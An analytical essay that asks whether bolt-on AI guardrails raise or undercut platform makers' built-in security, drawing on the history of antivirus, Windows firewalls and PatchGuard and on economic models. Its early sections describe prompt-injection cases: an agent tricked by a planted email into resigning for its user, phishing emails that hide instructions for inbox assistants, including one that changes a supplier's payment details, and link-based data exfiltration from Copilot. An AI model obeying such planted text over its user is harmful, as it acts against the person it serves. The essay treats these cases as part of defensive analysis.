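# Third-Party Guardrails or Built-In Safety for AI Platforms: The Record of Antivirus, Web Firewalls and Email Security

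## What bolt-on and built-in security are, and what would count as raising the baseline

AI guardrails are software placed around an AI model to check its inputs, outputs or attempted actions and block or alter some of them. AI model makers build some guardrails themselves, and other companies sell more. A guardrail in the network path between the model and its users or data is usually called an AI firewall. Zeltser and Sounil Yu's catalogue of AI security products lists more than a hundred that protect or monitor the data passing through running AI systems, the largest group in the catalogue. The security industry has sold similar add-ons for decades, including antivirus for personal computers, firewalls for websites and filters for email. Buyers of an add-on get protection that the underlying product lacks. The effect on everyone else is less clear, because the add-on may push the product's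 maker to fix the weakness or may remove the maker's need to fix it.

### A hostile email, and two places to stop it

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a test that shows the kind of weakness at issue. Atlas is a web browser containing an agent, an AI model that can use tools and take actions as well as write text. The attacker put an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated the planted text as an order, and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply. The attacker was another AI model, which OpenAI had trained to find such attacks.

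Criminals have since sent emails of this type to real inboxes. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security vendor Barracuda analysed. In it, one message carried both a conventional lure for the human reader and hidden text for the assistant that summarises the inbox. The senders hide such text in HTML comments, invisible type or zero-width characters. In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email contained instructions for the assistant to add a fake priority task that changed a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

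This attack is called prompt injection, in which an AI system wrongly treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the problem to how language models read. A model receives the developer's instructions and the stranger's email as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no inherent line between instructions and data. A jailbreak is a different attack, in which the user tries to make a model produce what its maker meant it to refuse. The Atlas user was the victim of the attack and had not attempted a jailbreak.

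OpenAI could prevent the resignation letter by limiting what the agent may do. David C relays a simple rule from an online exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. A stranger cannot send mail from the user's account, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's email cannot either. Atlas has milder limits. The agent should ask for confirmation before it sends an email, and users can run it without access to the sites where they have accounts. All such limits make the agent less useful. For example, an assistant that may not act on outside mail is a poor one for someone whose work arrives that way.

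Alternatively, the customer could buy a filter from another company that would inspect each email before the agent sees it, strip out hidden text and hold back messages that look like attacks. The filter needs little or no help from OpenAI and doesn't change what the agent can do. But it has to recognise the attack, and David C warns that an attacker can rephrase an injected instruction in endless ways.

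### Who supplies the protection

The platform maker is the company or project that makes the system others build on or use, such as an operating system, a mail service, an AI model or an agent framework. A bolt-on product is a security product that another company adds to the platform after it ships. Built-in protection is whatever protection the platform maker designs into the platform. An insecure default is a setting or design that leaves users exposed unless they change it or buy something. An example would be an agent that reads strangers' mail and can then send mail without asking the user.

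The word "guardrail" describes a mechanism, whoever supplies it, and platform makers ship guardrails too. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) separates guardrails, which run around the model, from safety that developers train into it. Platform makers can use both, but an outside vendor cannot retrain somebody else's model. After the resignation test, OpenAI trained the agent against the attacks that its automated attacker had found and sent the new version to all Atlas users.

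A company can also be both a customer and a platform maker. A firm that builds a customer-service agent on OpenAI's model is OpenAI's customer, but it is the platform maker for the shops that use the agent. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that AI developers often leave security to the model, through ambiguous prompts, or to end users who cannot fully assess the risks. It proposes ready-made components that a developer can add with a simple call, such as a hardened sandbox (a sealed-off space in which the agent runs). The sandbox counts as built-in protection for the agent's users if the developer ships it inside the agent, whoever wrote the code, and as a bolt-on if each user has to find and buy it.

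### Built in, switched on, and included in the price

Built-in protection can still fail to reach people, because the maker may leave it switched off or charge extra for it. Discussions of secure software often treat being built in, switched on and free as a single property, sometimes on purpose. In 2023 the US agencies CISA, NSA and FBI and many foreign partners issued joint guidance, which appears in Australia as the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Overview*. It defines "secure by default" products as ones that resist common attacks out of the box at no added charge, and compares such protection to the seatbelts in every new car. That is a reasonable demand to make of manufacturers, but a description of what they actually do needs to treat the three properties separately, as some recent defences against prompt injection show.

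OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a setting that limits or turns off features connecting ChatGPT to the web and outside services. Enterprise plans got it in February 2026, and a rollout to personal accounts began in June. It is built in, but users have to turn it on. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting makes it harder for an injected instruction to send data out, but users lose some useful features.

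Microsoft's new filter, by contrast, is on by default. Microsoft (2026) announced it in July 2026 as part of Defender for Office 365, its email security service, to detect prompt injections aimed at AI assistants. A revised notice from Microsoft (2026) moved general release to October and confirmed the default setting for organisations with Defender's Plan 2 or the Microsoft 365 E5 subscription. The filter quarantines emails that it identifies with high confidence. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) also mentions a Microsoft control that stops Copilot, the company's AI assistant, from using external email at all, which is closer to the limit on privileges that David C recommends.

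| Protection against injected instructions | From the platform maker? | On without any action? | Extra purchase? | Reaches a user who buys and changes nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained agent in Atlas | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT | Yes | No | No, on eligible accounts | No |
| Prompt-injection filter in Defender | Yes | Yes, for eligible customers | Plan 2 or E5 | No |
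| Filter from an outside vendor | No | No | Yes | No |

### Baseline and average

The last column defines the security baseline, which is the protection of a user who buys nothing extra and changes no settings. "User" means whoever buys the product and controls its settings, so a company that buys a filter for ten thousand employees is one user who has bought something. Users at the baseline are often small organisations. The joint guidance says they generally lack the expertise, money and time to research, buy, staff and monitor additional security products. It also repeats a trade saying that the industry needs "more secure products, not more security products".

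A product can raise average protection a good deal without raising the baseline. Suppose a platform has 100 customers, each customer receives 10 attacks, and the platform on its own stops none of them. An outside company sells a filter that stops 90% of attacks, and 20 customers buy it. The filter stops 180 of the 200 attacks on those customers, which raises the average across the platform's 1,000 attacks from 0% to 18% (0.2 × 0.9). The baseline stays at zero because the other 80 customers still suffer all 10 of their attacks.

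Suppose instead that the platform maker changes a default, and the change stops half of the attacks on every customer. It stops 500 of the 1,000 attacks, and each customer still suffers five, so the average and the baseline are both 50%. For the filter to match that average, 56 of the 100 customers would have to buy it, and the other 44 would still have no protection.

On the same figures, a customer with the filter suffers one attack, compared with five under the new default alone, which is why people still buy filters. A bank would be foolish to turn that down for the sake of the baseline. The two can also be used together. If the default changes and 20 customers still pay for the filter, the average is between 58% and 60%, depending on how many of the same attacks both catch.

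These numbers are invented, and the most doubtful assumption is that attacks fall evenly. Attackers may prefer large companies, which have more to steal and are more likely to buy protection. If half the attacks go to the 20 buyers, the filter stops 45% of the total. Or attackers may learn who has a filter and target those who don't. If only 5% of the attacks go to buyers, the filter stops 4.5% of the total, and each unprotected customer faces nearly 12 attacks instead of 10. The baseline as a percentage has not changed, but customers at the baseline are worse off than if nobody had bought the filter.

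For prompt injection, the share of attacks that fail is a more useful measure of security than whether a system is free of flaws, because a complete fix may not exist. A baseline of 50% would also disappoint anyone who takes "secure" to mean free of flaws, a view that TaoSecurity's *Response to Bruce Schneier Wired Story* (2007) called one-dimensional thinking.

### Two hypotheses

TaoSecurity was answering Bruce Schneier's *Do We Really Need a Security Industry?* (2007), the best-known statement of the case against bolt-on security. Schneier argued that the industry exists because computer products are not naturally secure. In his view, money spent on aftermarket products may make up for the insecurity, but it does nothing to improve the original products and sustains companies that would lose income if the internet became safer. A few days earlier, *Schneier Questions Need for Security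 Industry* (Sturgeon, 2007) had quoted him telling a security trade show that "E-mail should already be secure". Jen Easterly, who directed CISA from 2021 to 2025, gave much the same history in The Long Game's *America’s Cybersecurity Crisis Starts With Software (w/Jen Easterly)* (2026). She said that vendors put speed, features and cost ahead of security, and that the bolt-ons that followed grew into a multi-billion-dollar industry.

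It is hard to dispute that bolt-ons arose because platforms were weak. The substitution hypothesis is the separate claim that bolt-ons also keep platforms weak, by taking the place of fixes that platform makers would otherwise have made. Under this hypothesis, the customers with the most to lose protect themselves with a bolt-on and stop complaining, so the maker gives the fix a lower priority. If the hypothesis is right, defaults should stay weak longest where a product is on sale to compensate for them.

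The rival hypothesis is that bolt-on products end up raising the baseline. Outside vendors show that a protection works and that people want it, and they look for flaws because finding them is good publicity. If the hypothesis is right, we would expect platform makers to adopt the products' functions as defaults or fix the flaws that vendors expose. In a recent example of such a fix, Simonovich (2026), who works for Cato Networks, a company that sells AI security products, disclosed three ways to make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data through an email, without a click from the victim, in *ReLeak* on December 3, 2026. Microsoft has patched all three, as Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, so Copilot users benefit whether or not they are Cato customers. Cato knows of no customers affected.

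It is less clear how much ReLeak supports the hypothesis. Faisal also reports that the finders say "too little progress has been made" since the same team exposed EchoLeak, a similar flaw. Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’* describes that flaw as another variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. In this attack, injected text makes the assistant put private data in the address of a link, and the data goes to the attacker's server. Cato has a commercial reason to find progress slow. But patching flaws one at a time improves security less than changing the design that allows them.

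A weak default alongside a thriving market is poor evidence that the market delays fixes, because products tend to appear where problems are hard. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete remedy. If that is right, customers would buy filters however hard platform makers tried to fix it. Better evidence that products take the place of built-in fixes would be a fix that the maker had available but left switched off, or a flaw that the maker fixed later than a comparable one because a product already covered it.

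Both hypotheses can hold for the same product at different times. A bolt-on may relieve pressure on a platform maker for ten years and then provide the design for the default that replaces it. Schneier's essay already includes part of this idea, predicting that security products would disappear into larger services, and Techdirt's *The End Of The Security Industry Not So Unrealistic* (2007) replied that the large technology companies were already building security in. This is called absorption, and its effect on the baseline depends on the form it takes. Zeltser counts more than one in ten of the AI security products in the catalogue as already acquired. When a larger security company buys a guardrail and sells it as part of a suite, users who buy nothing are no better protected. They benefit only if a platform maker takes over the function and turns it on for everyone at no extra charge.

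AI guardrails have been on sale for only a few years, which is too short a time to tell which hypothesis fits them. Antivirus, web application firewalls and email security have histories long enough to show when a platform maker fixed its defaults and what was on sale in the meantime. Like guardrail vendors today, outside companies in these three markets sold filters against hostile files, requests or messages, placed in front of a system that someone else could have changed.

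## Why platform makers leave defaults weak, and how a product changes the choice

### Costs that fall on someone else

American banks once had much less cash-machine fraud than banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, although they spent less on security. This was because an American bank had to pay for a disputed withdrawal unless it could prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In the other three countries, the customer bore the loss unless they could prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so the banks grew careless until epidemics of fraud forced them to act. Anderson (2001) concludes more generally in *Why Information Security is Hard* that problems can be expected where the party able to protect a system is not the party that suffers when it fails.

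Platform makers are often in the same position as those European banks. Economists call a cost that one party's decision puts on others an externality. If a stranger's email had made the Atlas agent resign from a user's real job, the user would have borne most of the harm, and OpenAI would have suffered some embarrassment. Embarrassment gives a maker some reason to fix the problem, but a maker that weighs only its own losses will skip some fixes whose total benefit to everyone exceeds their cost.

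The rush to market also encourages weak defaults. A platform becomes more valuable to each user as more people join, and users find it hard to leave once they have settled on one, so the company that gets in early tends to win. Anderson argues that "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" is perfectly rational in such a market. The maker also has to attract developers, whose applications bring in users, and strict security makes developers' work harder. Windows NT had access controls, but they often made no difference because most applications ran with administrator privileges or needed equally dangerous services. An agent framework that requires confirmation before every risky action could likewise lose developers to a more permissive one.

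### When buyers cannot judge security

Customers could punish a weak default by paying less for the platform, if they could tell it was weak. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show what can happen when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2, each owner values a car at its quality, and each buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. Only the owner knows a car's quality. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell, so the average car on offer has quality *p*/2. Buyers value that car at three quarters of *p*, so they won't buy. No car is sold at any price, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

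Software buyers have a similar problem. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) describes software security as a lemons market, in which vendors have a reason to sell insecure products because buyers can't tell them from secure ones. It also mentions that the price brokers offer for a working attack could be a signal of quality. A high price suggests that attacks are hard to find. Few customers choosing an email service or an AI agent are likely to look up that price.

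The same ignorance affects buyers of bolt-on products. Anderson uses Akerlof's theory to explain why bad security products drive out good ones even where sellers compete. After a month without incidents, the owner of a filter may not know whether it stopped attacks or there were none. Managers often buy a product they know is mediocre from a famous supplier because they won't be fired for it. Certification should help, but under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, the vendor chose and paid the evaluator, which gave it a reason to look for the most lenient one. A poor filter can therefore sell well and leave its buyers more exposed than they think.

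### Making the maker pay

Legal liability would make the company that could prevent the losses bear some of them. Kim, Chen and Mukhopadhyay (2009), in *An Economic Analysis of the Software Market with a Risk-Sharing Mechanism*, attribute vendors' weak incentives to the lack of such liability. Schneier, in *Information Security and Externalities*, argues that responsibility should be shared among the seller of the flawed software, the author of the attack tool, the attacker and the owner of the network. He complains that the owner currently bears the whole cost. Lam (2015) reaches a compatible result in a formal model, where partial liability combined with a security standard can produce the best outcome for society if a firm can take several kinds of precaution.

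How well vendor liability works depends on how common zero-day attacks are, meaning attacks that come before a patch exists. *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) compares three policies: making the vendor pay for users' losses, making it pay users' costs of installing patches, and imposing a security standard. When zero-day attacks are rare, liability for losses can increase the vendor's investment in the long run, but a standard can do better. When they are common, liability for losses is ineffective, and partial liability for patching costs works best if those costs are fairly low.

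Prompt injection looks more like the second environment, since attackers can keep rewording an instruction that a model has been trained to resist. If the comparison holds, making AI companies pay for their customers' losses might change their investment less than hoped.

### A worked example

Some invented figures make it easier to see how a bolt-on product changes the maker's choice. Suppose an insecure default costs each customer 20 in expected losses over the life of the product. A fix would cut this to 8 and cost the maker 5 per customer. The maker bears half of all losses, through lower prices, lost sales, support costs and damage to its name. The fix saves 12 per customer, and the maker's half of that is 6, which is more than the 5 it spends, so it fixes the default.

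Now an outside company sells a filter that halves the losses of anyone who uses it, and half of the customers buy it. Buyers lose 10 without the fix and 4 with it, so the fix saves them 6. The average saving across all customers falls from 12 to 9. The maker's half of that is 4.5, which no longer covers the cost of the fix, so the default stays weak. Customers without the filter have an expected loss of 20, compared with 8 if the filter didn't exist. Buyers are also worse off, because they lose 10 instead of 8 and have paid for the filter.

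But suppose the filter company also publishes the attacks it sees and identifies the default that let them in. Customers start to blame the maker for the default, and the maker's share of the losses rises to 60%. The maker now gains 5.4 (60% of 9) from fixing the default, so it does.

| Situation | Average saving from the fix | Maker's share | Maker's gain, against a cost of 5 | Does the maker fix it? | Expected loss of a non-buyer |
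|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter on sale | 12 | 50% | 6 | Yes | 8 |
| Half of customers buy a filter | 9 | 50% | 4.5 | No | 20 |
| Half buy, and the vendor publishes its findings | 9 | 60% | 5.4 | Yes | 8 |

So a product can make the maker more or less likely to make the fix, depending on whether it mainly exposes losses to the maker or hides them. If half of the customers use a filter, the maker's share has to exceed about 56% for the fix to pay off, compared with about 42% when no filter is on sale.

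The product could also reduce the maker's share. Once a filter exists, people may blame customers who are attacked for not buying it, much as British banks blamed their customers. If that cut the maker's share to 40%, the fix would bring in at most 4.8, and the maker would skip it even if the filter stopped no attacks.

The effect also depends on how many customers buy the product. At a 50% share, this filter cancels the fix only if more than a third of customers buy it. Dey, Lahiri and Zhang, in *Hacker Behavior, Network Effects, and the Security Software Market*, describe a market with more than eighty vendors but relatively low coverage. Low coverage makes a product less likely to change the maker's mind, but if one does, more people are left exposed. The maker may also focus far more on its largest customers, who are the most likely to buy such a product.

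The example assumes that the filter catches the same proportion of attacks with or without the fix. If the filter catches only attacks that the fix would also have stopped, the fix saves a buyer 2 and the maker's gain drops to 3.5. If the two overlap as little as possible, together they stop every attack, and the fix saves a buyer 10. The maker then gains 5.5, so it fixes the default without anyone publishing anything. A filter therefore harms the baseline most when it covers a weakness that the maker could have removed.

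Timing alone can decide whether a platform maker keeps a fix. Suppose the filter costs 6 and saves a customer 10 on the unfixed platform but only 4 on the fixed one, where nobody would buy it. A maker that acts before the filter appears therefore has good reason to keep the fix. If the filter comes first and half the customers buy it, the fix isn't worth its cost to the maker.

People take more risks when they feel protected, which economists call risk compensation. A company with a filter may let its agent read more mail or make larger payments. If buyers take 50% more risk, their expected loss on the unfixed platform is 15 instead of 10. They get a more useful agent but only half the protection they paid for. The extra risk also restores part of the maker's motive to fix the platform. The fix now saves each buyer 9 and raises the average saving to 10.5. The maker's half of that average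 is 5.25, just enough to justify the fix.

### When one customer's security depends on another's

In the example, each customer's losses are separate, but many attacks spread to others. According to Anderson, the economist Hal Varian remarked that people might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect themselves, but hardly $1 to stop their computers attacking Amazon or Microsoft. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, study firms whose risk depends on what other firms do. When the firms are alike, there are often two stable outcomes, one in which every firm invests in protection and one in which none does.

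Another example with invented numbers shows why. A firm faces a 10% chance of an attack that would cost it 100, so protection against that attack is worth 10. If an unprotected neighbour has a 30% chance of passing on an infection that the firm's protection can't stop, the firm may suffer the loss anyway, so its protection is worth only 7. At a price of 8, the firm buys protection only if the neighbour does. With ten such unprotected neighbours, protection is worth about 0.3. A secure default avoids the problem by protecting everyone at once.

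Some products do stop infections that arrive from other customers. Each sale then makes attacks rarer for everyone, including people who buy nothing, which gives the next person less reason to buy. Dey, Lahiri and Zhang propose this negative network effect as one reason for the low coverage. Where attacks spread between customers, a third-party product can help non-buyers even if the platform maker does nothing.

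### Two formal models

Kim (2007), a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, models a software maker with no competitors and no legal liability. The maker can charge more for safer software, and its most profitable price rises by half of any reduction in expected loss. It still invests too little in security, stopping when one more unit of spending would prevent four units of loss. A planner acting for society would continue until one more unit prevented only two.

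In Kim's model, outside security products or insurance reduce the pressure on the maker to do better. The maker welcomes them, because it has less need to invest when customers manage their own security. The model therefore yields the substitution hypothesis, but only for a monopolist, and AI companies have competitors.

Kim's results on liability also complicate the worked example, in which making the maker bear more of the losses always favours the fix. In Kim's model, liability adds a cost to every copy sold, and too much liability leads the maker to cut security. Suppose perfect security would cost as much per potential customer as the software's functions are worth to the customer who values them most. By Kim's formula, security then falls below its original level once the maker is liable for more than about 32% of losses.

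*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it. Both can add safety, at rising cost, and they share revenue that grows with the safety of the finished product. With equal costs and an even split of revenue, each adds 0.25 and the product reaches a safety level of 0.50. A regulator then requires the specialist alone to deliver at least 0.49, slightly less than the two reached without a rule.

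The AI company can then cut its own contribution to zero, because the specialist has to supply the whole 0.49 or leave the market. Safety falls by 0.01, the AI company's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25, and the specialist's profit falls from 0.19 to almost nothing. Compared with no regulation, minimum levels of 0.5 for the AI company and 1 for the finished product would raise safety and both companies' profits.

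A rule that required businesses to put guardrails around their agents but required nothing of the underlying AI's maker would resemble the weak rule in this model. A voluntary market for guardrails differs because the maker can't count on every customer to buy them.

### What specialists add, and what they stand to lose

Outside specialists have some advantages over a platform maker. A company that filters traffic on several platforms can spot an attack on one and block it on the others, while each maker sees mainly its own platform. The specialist can often act faster too, because a bad filter rule affects only its own customers and is easy to withdraw, whereas a new default may break thousands of applications. It is also free to criticise the maker, because its customers pay it. Anderson's account of evaluators shows how scrutiny weakens when the company under examination pays for it.

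Having more people look for flaws is also useful in itself, because different testers find different ones. In Anderson's illustration, a defender who has found 100,000 of the million bugs in a large product still has only a 10% chance of having found the one a particular attacker knows about. Outside researchers add to the total, but they too find flaws one at a time. Only the maker can use most of Anderson's remedies, such as a new compiler that removes a whole class of bugs at once, or a security-critical core small enough to check thoroughly.

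Specialists also benefit when the problem lasts. In the worked example, the filter is worth 10 to a buyer while the default is weak and 4 after the fix, so the fix removes 60% of what the vendor could charge. Publishing a single flaw brings the vendor attention and customers, but a general fix for that kind of flaw costs it money. Such a company would probably publicise flaws eagerly and campaign less energetically for better defaults, and antivirus firms faced a similar accusation over Windows in 2006. Competition weakens the motive, because one vendor among eighty can't prevent a fix by staying quiet and loses the publicity if a rival publishes first. Owners who hope to sell the business to a larger company may also care more about its reputation than about how long a flaw lasts.

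The conflict is sharper when the platform maker also sells the filter, because fixing the default in the example would lose it as much as 6 in filter revenue from each buyer. Anderson quotes the nineteenth-century economist Jules Dupuit on railways that left third-class carriages without roofs, which would have been cheap to add, so that passengers who could afford second class would pay for it. Software companies often similarly disable features for customers on the cheapest plan. Microsoft's prompt-injection filter comes with its more expensive subscriptions, which fits this pattern but isn't by itself evidence that Microsoft is withholding a fix from everyone else.

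### Evidence from real companies

A brief search found no empirical study of whether add-on protection reduces platform makers' own investment in security. The nearest evidence is WhiteHat Security's *Website Security Statistics Report* (2013). WhiteHat, which sold security testing for websites, surveyed 76 organisations about their practices and compared the answers with the flaws it had found on their sites. The 55% with a web application firewall, a filter for hostile requests, had 11% more serious flaws than the others, took 8% longer to fix them and fixed a 7% smaller share of them.

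This is what substitution would look like, but the comparison is weak. It covers about 42 organisations with a firewall and 34 without, few enough for such differences to arise by chance. WhiteHat suggests that some organisations may have bought the firewall because their sites were already in bad shape, and that others may have become overconfident, which would be risk compensation. Organisations that analysed their source code for flaws also had 15% more flaws than those that didn't, and fixed them 26% slower. Code analysis doesn't block attacks, so a company that uses it has little excuse to leave a flaw in place. The similar result therefore makes it more plausible that firewall buyers' sites were already in bad shape.

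Another of WhiteHat's findings fits the idea that exposed losses lead to fixes. The 23% of organisations that had suffered a breach through a website flaw had 51% fewer flaws than the rest and fixed them 18% faster, possibly because they had tightened their security afterwards. All the organisations WhiteHat studied were protecting their own sites, so the company that bought the firewall also owned the faulty code and bore much of the loss from any flaw it left. A platform maker whose customers buy the filters bears less of the loss, so filters could replace fixes more often there than at the organisations WhiteHat studied.

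## Antivirus: from add-on to part of Windows

For many years, Windows customers bought their protection from other companies. Microsoft included a licensed scanner with MS-DOS 6 in 1993 but left it out of Windows 95, and for the next seventeen years Windows users had no antivirus unless they bought or downloaded it. By 2020, Microsoft's own scanner, Defender, ran on over half a billion computers, more than half of all Windows machines, according to *Initial growth rates of malware epidemics fail to predict their reach* (2020). In the meantime, Microsoft also changed several defaults unrelated to scanning and fought part of the antivirus industry over one of them.

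### How a scanner works

The oldest method is the signature. An antivirus company obtains a malicious program, picks out a sequence of bytes that ordinary software doesn't contain, and sends it to customers' computers, where the scanner looks for it in every file. Signatures rarely cause false alarms, but a company can create one only after somebody has caught the program, and the program's author can often avoid detection by scrambling the file.

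Heuristics are rules of thumb for judging programs that nobody has seen before. A scanner might add up points for suspicious features, such as code that unpacks itself in memory and then tries to alter other programs, and block anything above a threshold. Some legitimate installers do similar things, so a lower threshold catches more malware but also blocks more legitimate software. With behaviour monitoring, the scanner watches what a program does as it runs. It can detect a program that starts encrypting hundreds of documents even if it doesn't recognise the code, but some of the documents will already have been encrypted.

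Vendors have added further layers of protection, including warnings about dangerous web addresses, ratings of a file's reputation, and online databases that scanners check on demand instead of waiting for the next update (Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues, *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks*, 2018). Millions of customers' computers supply data to those databases, so a vendor that sees a new file on one machine can block it on the others.

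No combination of methods can detect viruses perfectly, as Fred Cohen proved in 1984. He defined a virus as a program that spreads by putting copies of itself into other programs. Suppose a detector could always tell whether a program is a virus. Someone could then write a program that runs the detector on itself, does nothing if the answer is "virus", and spreads if the answer is "not a virus". Either answer would be wrong, so the perfect detector can't exist. Every real scanner must therefore miss some viruses, flag some harmless programs, or fail to reach a verdict on some programs. The proof, which has a counterpart for AI guardrails, doesn't limit how well a scanner can do against the programs that criminals actually write.

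A scanner also needs deep access to the system, because it has to act before a file opens. Programs open files through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, the disk and every running program. A scanner with a component in the kernel can hold a request to open a file, inspect the file and refuse the request. Windows has long had an official way to do this, called a filter driver (Seltzer, 2006, *Security, Hypocrisy and the Kernel Patching Spat*).

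Some vendors went further and altered the running kernel. Windows keeps a table with one pointer for each service that programs can request from the kernel. If a driver replaces a pointer with the address of its own code, that code runs whenever any program requests the service, and it can change the result. The programmers Mark Russinovich and Bryce Cogswell had used this technique in 1996 for a monitoring tool. Sony used it in 2005 to hide copy-protection software on its customers' computers. Malware that hides this way is called a rootkit, and once in the kernel, it has as much power as the scanner looking for it.

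### The 2002 memo and a firewall that Windows already had

In a January 2002 memo on "Trustworthy Computing", Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features. Ben Fathi, who later ran Microsoft's security technology unit, called the memo "really a turning point for the company" in Mail & Guardian's *Antivirus vendors raise threats over Vista in Europe* (2006).

The memo came after the Code Red and Nimda worms spread through Microsoft's web server in 2001. John Pescatore, an analyst at Gartner, had advised companies hit by both worms to look at alternatives to that server. In terms of the previous section's worked example, the maker's share of the losses rose. Large customers threatened to leave, and antivirus products could do little to keep them from leaving, because a worm that enters through a network service can take over a machine without leaving a file to scan.

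The first big change for people who hadn't bought security software came in August 2004, when Microsoft released Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, a free update that turned on the system's built-in firewall. XP had shipped in 2001 with a firewall that rejected connections the user hadn't asked for, but Microsoft left it off by default, partly because it could break programs that relied on such connections. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread by exploiting a flaw in a Windows service that listened for requests from the network, so it could infect a computer without the user clicking anything. Microsoft had published a patch about a month earlier, but many people had not installed it. The firewall would have stopped the worm on home computers even without the patch.

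For almost three years Microsoft left a working firewall turned off, while other companies sold personal firewalls to those who wanted one. The substitution hypothesis predicts this kind of case, but there is little sign that those sales caused the delay. Compatibility explains it well enough, and some of the best-known personal firewalls were free. Microsoft ended the delay because worms hurt so many customers at once that it could no longer treat the problem as theirs, not because the vendors had shown it how a firewall should work.

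Service Pack 2 also introduced the Windows Security Center, a panel that warned users if they had no working firewall or antivirus, or had turned off updates. The panel didn't provide antivirus, so people at the baseline got only a warning. It later became one of the two subjects of the dispute over Windows Vista.

### What PatchGuard blocked, and who objected

The other subject was Kernel Patch Protection, usually called PatchGuard. It checks the kernel for unauthorised changes, including to the table of pointers, and shuts the computer down if it finds any. Microsoft had already put it in the 64-bit editions of Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, where it attracted little attention. Vista, due at the end of 2006, would bring it to many more people.

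Agnitum, which made the Outpost firewall, objected in July. BillP Studios' *I Want My Kernel Patch Protection* (2006) quotes Agnitum's spokesman as saying the company had to install at the kernel level. Symantec and McAfee, the two largest antivirus companies, took up the complaint in September and October. Virus Bulletin's *McAfee joins Vista battle* (2006) reports that McAfee bought a full page in the Financial Times to accuse Microsoft of shutting security companies out of vital parts of the system.

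That overstated the case. PatchGuard stopped vendors from altering the running kernel, but they could still install kernel drivers, including the filter drivers that let a scanner check files. A Symantec engineer was more precise in Computerworld's *Competitors bicker over Vista security features*. Symantec's products sometimes patched the kernel to fight attackers who did the same, and PatchGuard would leave their behaviour blocking, intrusion prevention and tamper protection "somewhat degraded". These were the newest parts of the product, so the loss mattered, but ordinary scanning would still work.

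Symantec's security argument was better than its critics allowed. In *Security Vendors Reject Microsofts Call for Innovation* (Hines, 2006), Sarah Hicks, who managed Symantec's consumer products, said that hackers had already broken PatchGuard and that only Microsoft could repair it, by issuing patches. An outside product might detect a rootkit that had got past PatchGuard if Microsoft gave it access to the kernel. Symantec wanted Microsoft to grant vendors that access "in a certified way" and said it didn't want PatchGuard removed. Seltzer thought a list of approved exceptions would create new holes. Fathi rejected an off switch, arguing that virus writers would be the first to use it.

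Sophos, a British antivirus company, disagreed with Symantec and McAfee. Its consultant Graham Cluley told the Mail & Guardian that Sophos didn't feel locked out of anything and suspected "a communications problem". Sophos competed with Symantec and may have welcomed its difficulties. But PatchGuard restricted Sophos just as much, so Sophos would have had good reason to complain if PatchGuard had made good antivirus impossible.

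The dispute over the Security Center was more clearly about customers. Symantec wanted to turn off Microsoft's panel on its customers' machines, as Norton 2007 already did on XP, so that they would see only Symantec's panel. It argued that having two panels was confusing. Fathi replied that the larger vendors didn't want users to see the alternatives that Microsoft's panel listed. Sophos told the Mail & Guardian that in test versions of Vista, Symantec's software seemed to be "fibbing" to Microsoft's panel about its protection so that no warning appeared. The problem was soon fixed.

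Fathi made the broadest charge in early October, when he told Hines that the vendors wanted Microsoft to ship a less secure system "to keep the patients sick so they can keep serving up the medicine". This is a cruder form of the substitution hypothesis, with the vendors lobbying against built-in security instead of merely making it less urgent. Fathi had an interest too. He had told the Mail & Guardian that Microsoft made "zero money" from securing the platform, but since that summer the company had been selling OneCare, a security subscription that competed with Norton and McAfee. In Hines's article, Pescatore said that locking down the kernel was "badly needed" and that everyone would have praised PatchGuard if Microsoft had no security products of its own.

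### The European Commission and Microsoft's concession

Competition law gave the vendors their leverage. The European Commission and South Korea's competition authority had been talking to Microsoft about Vista since the spring of 2005, according to Galli (2006, *Microsoft*). In March 2006 Neelie Kroes, the EU's competition commissioner, named five areas of concern, according to Microsoft's general counsel (Microsoft, *Brad Smith Press Conference Transcript*). Symantec said it had made no formal complaint and was only answering the Commission's questions.

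Microsoft said in September that Vista might reach Europe late or with weaker security. Fathi inferred from the Commission's questions that it wanted Microsoft to remove the Security Center. Kroes denied in a letter to the Financial Times that she meant to stop Microsoft from making Windows more secure.

On October 13 Microsoft announced that Vista would ship on time everywhere. CRN's *Microsoft Opening Up Vista Kernel To Security Vendors* describes the two changes that mattered to the antivirus companies. Microsoft would write new interfaces to give their products information from the kernel, and the Security Center would not repeat alerts for users who had a rival panel. Pescatore called these "acceptable compromises". Cherry's *Draft Kernel Patch Protection API Published* (2007) reports that Microsoft published a first draft of the kernel interfaces in December.

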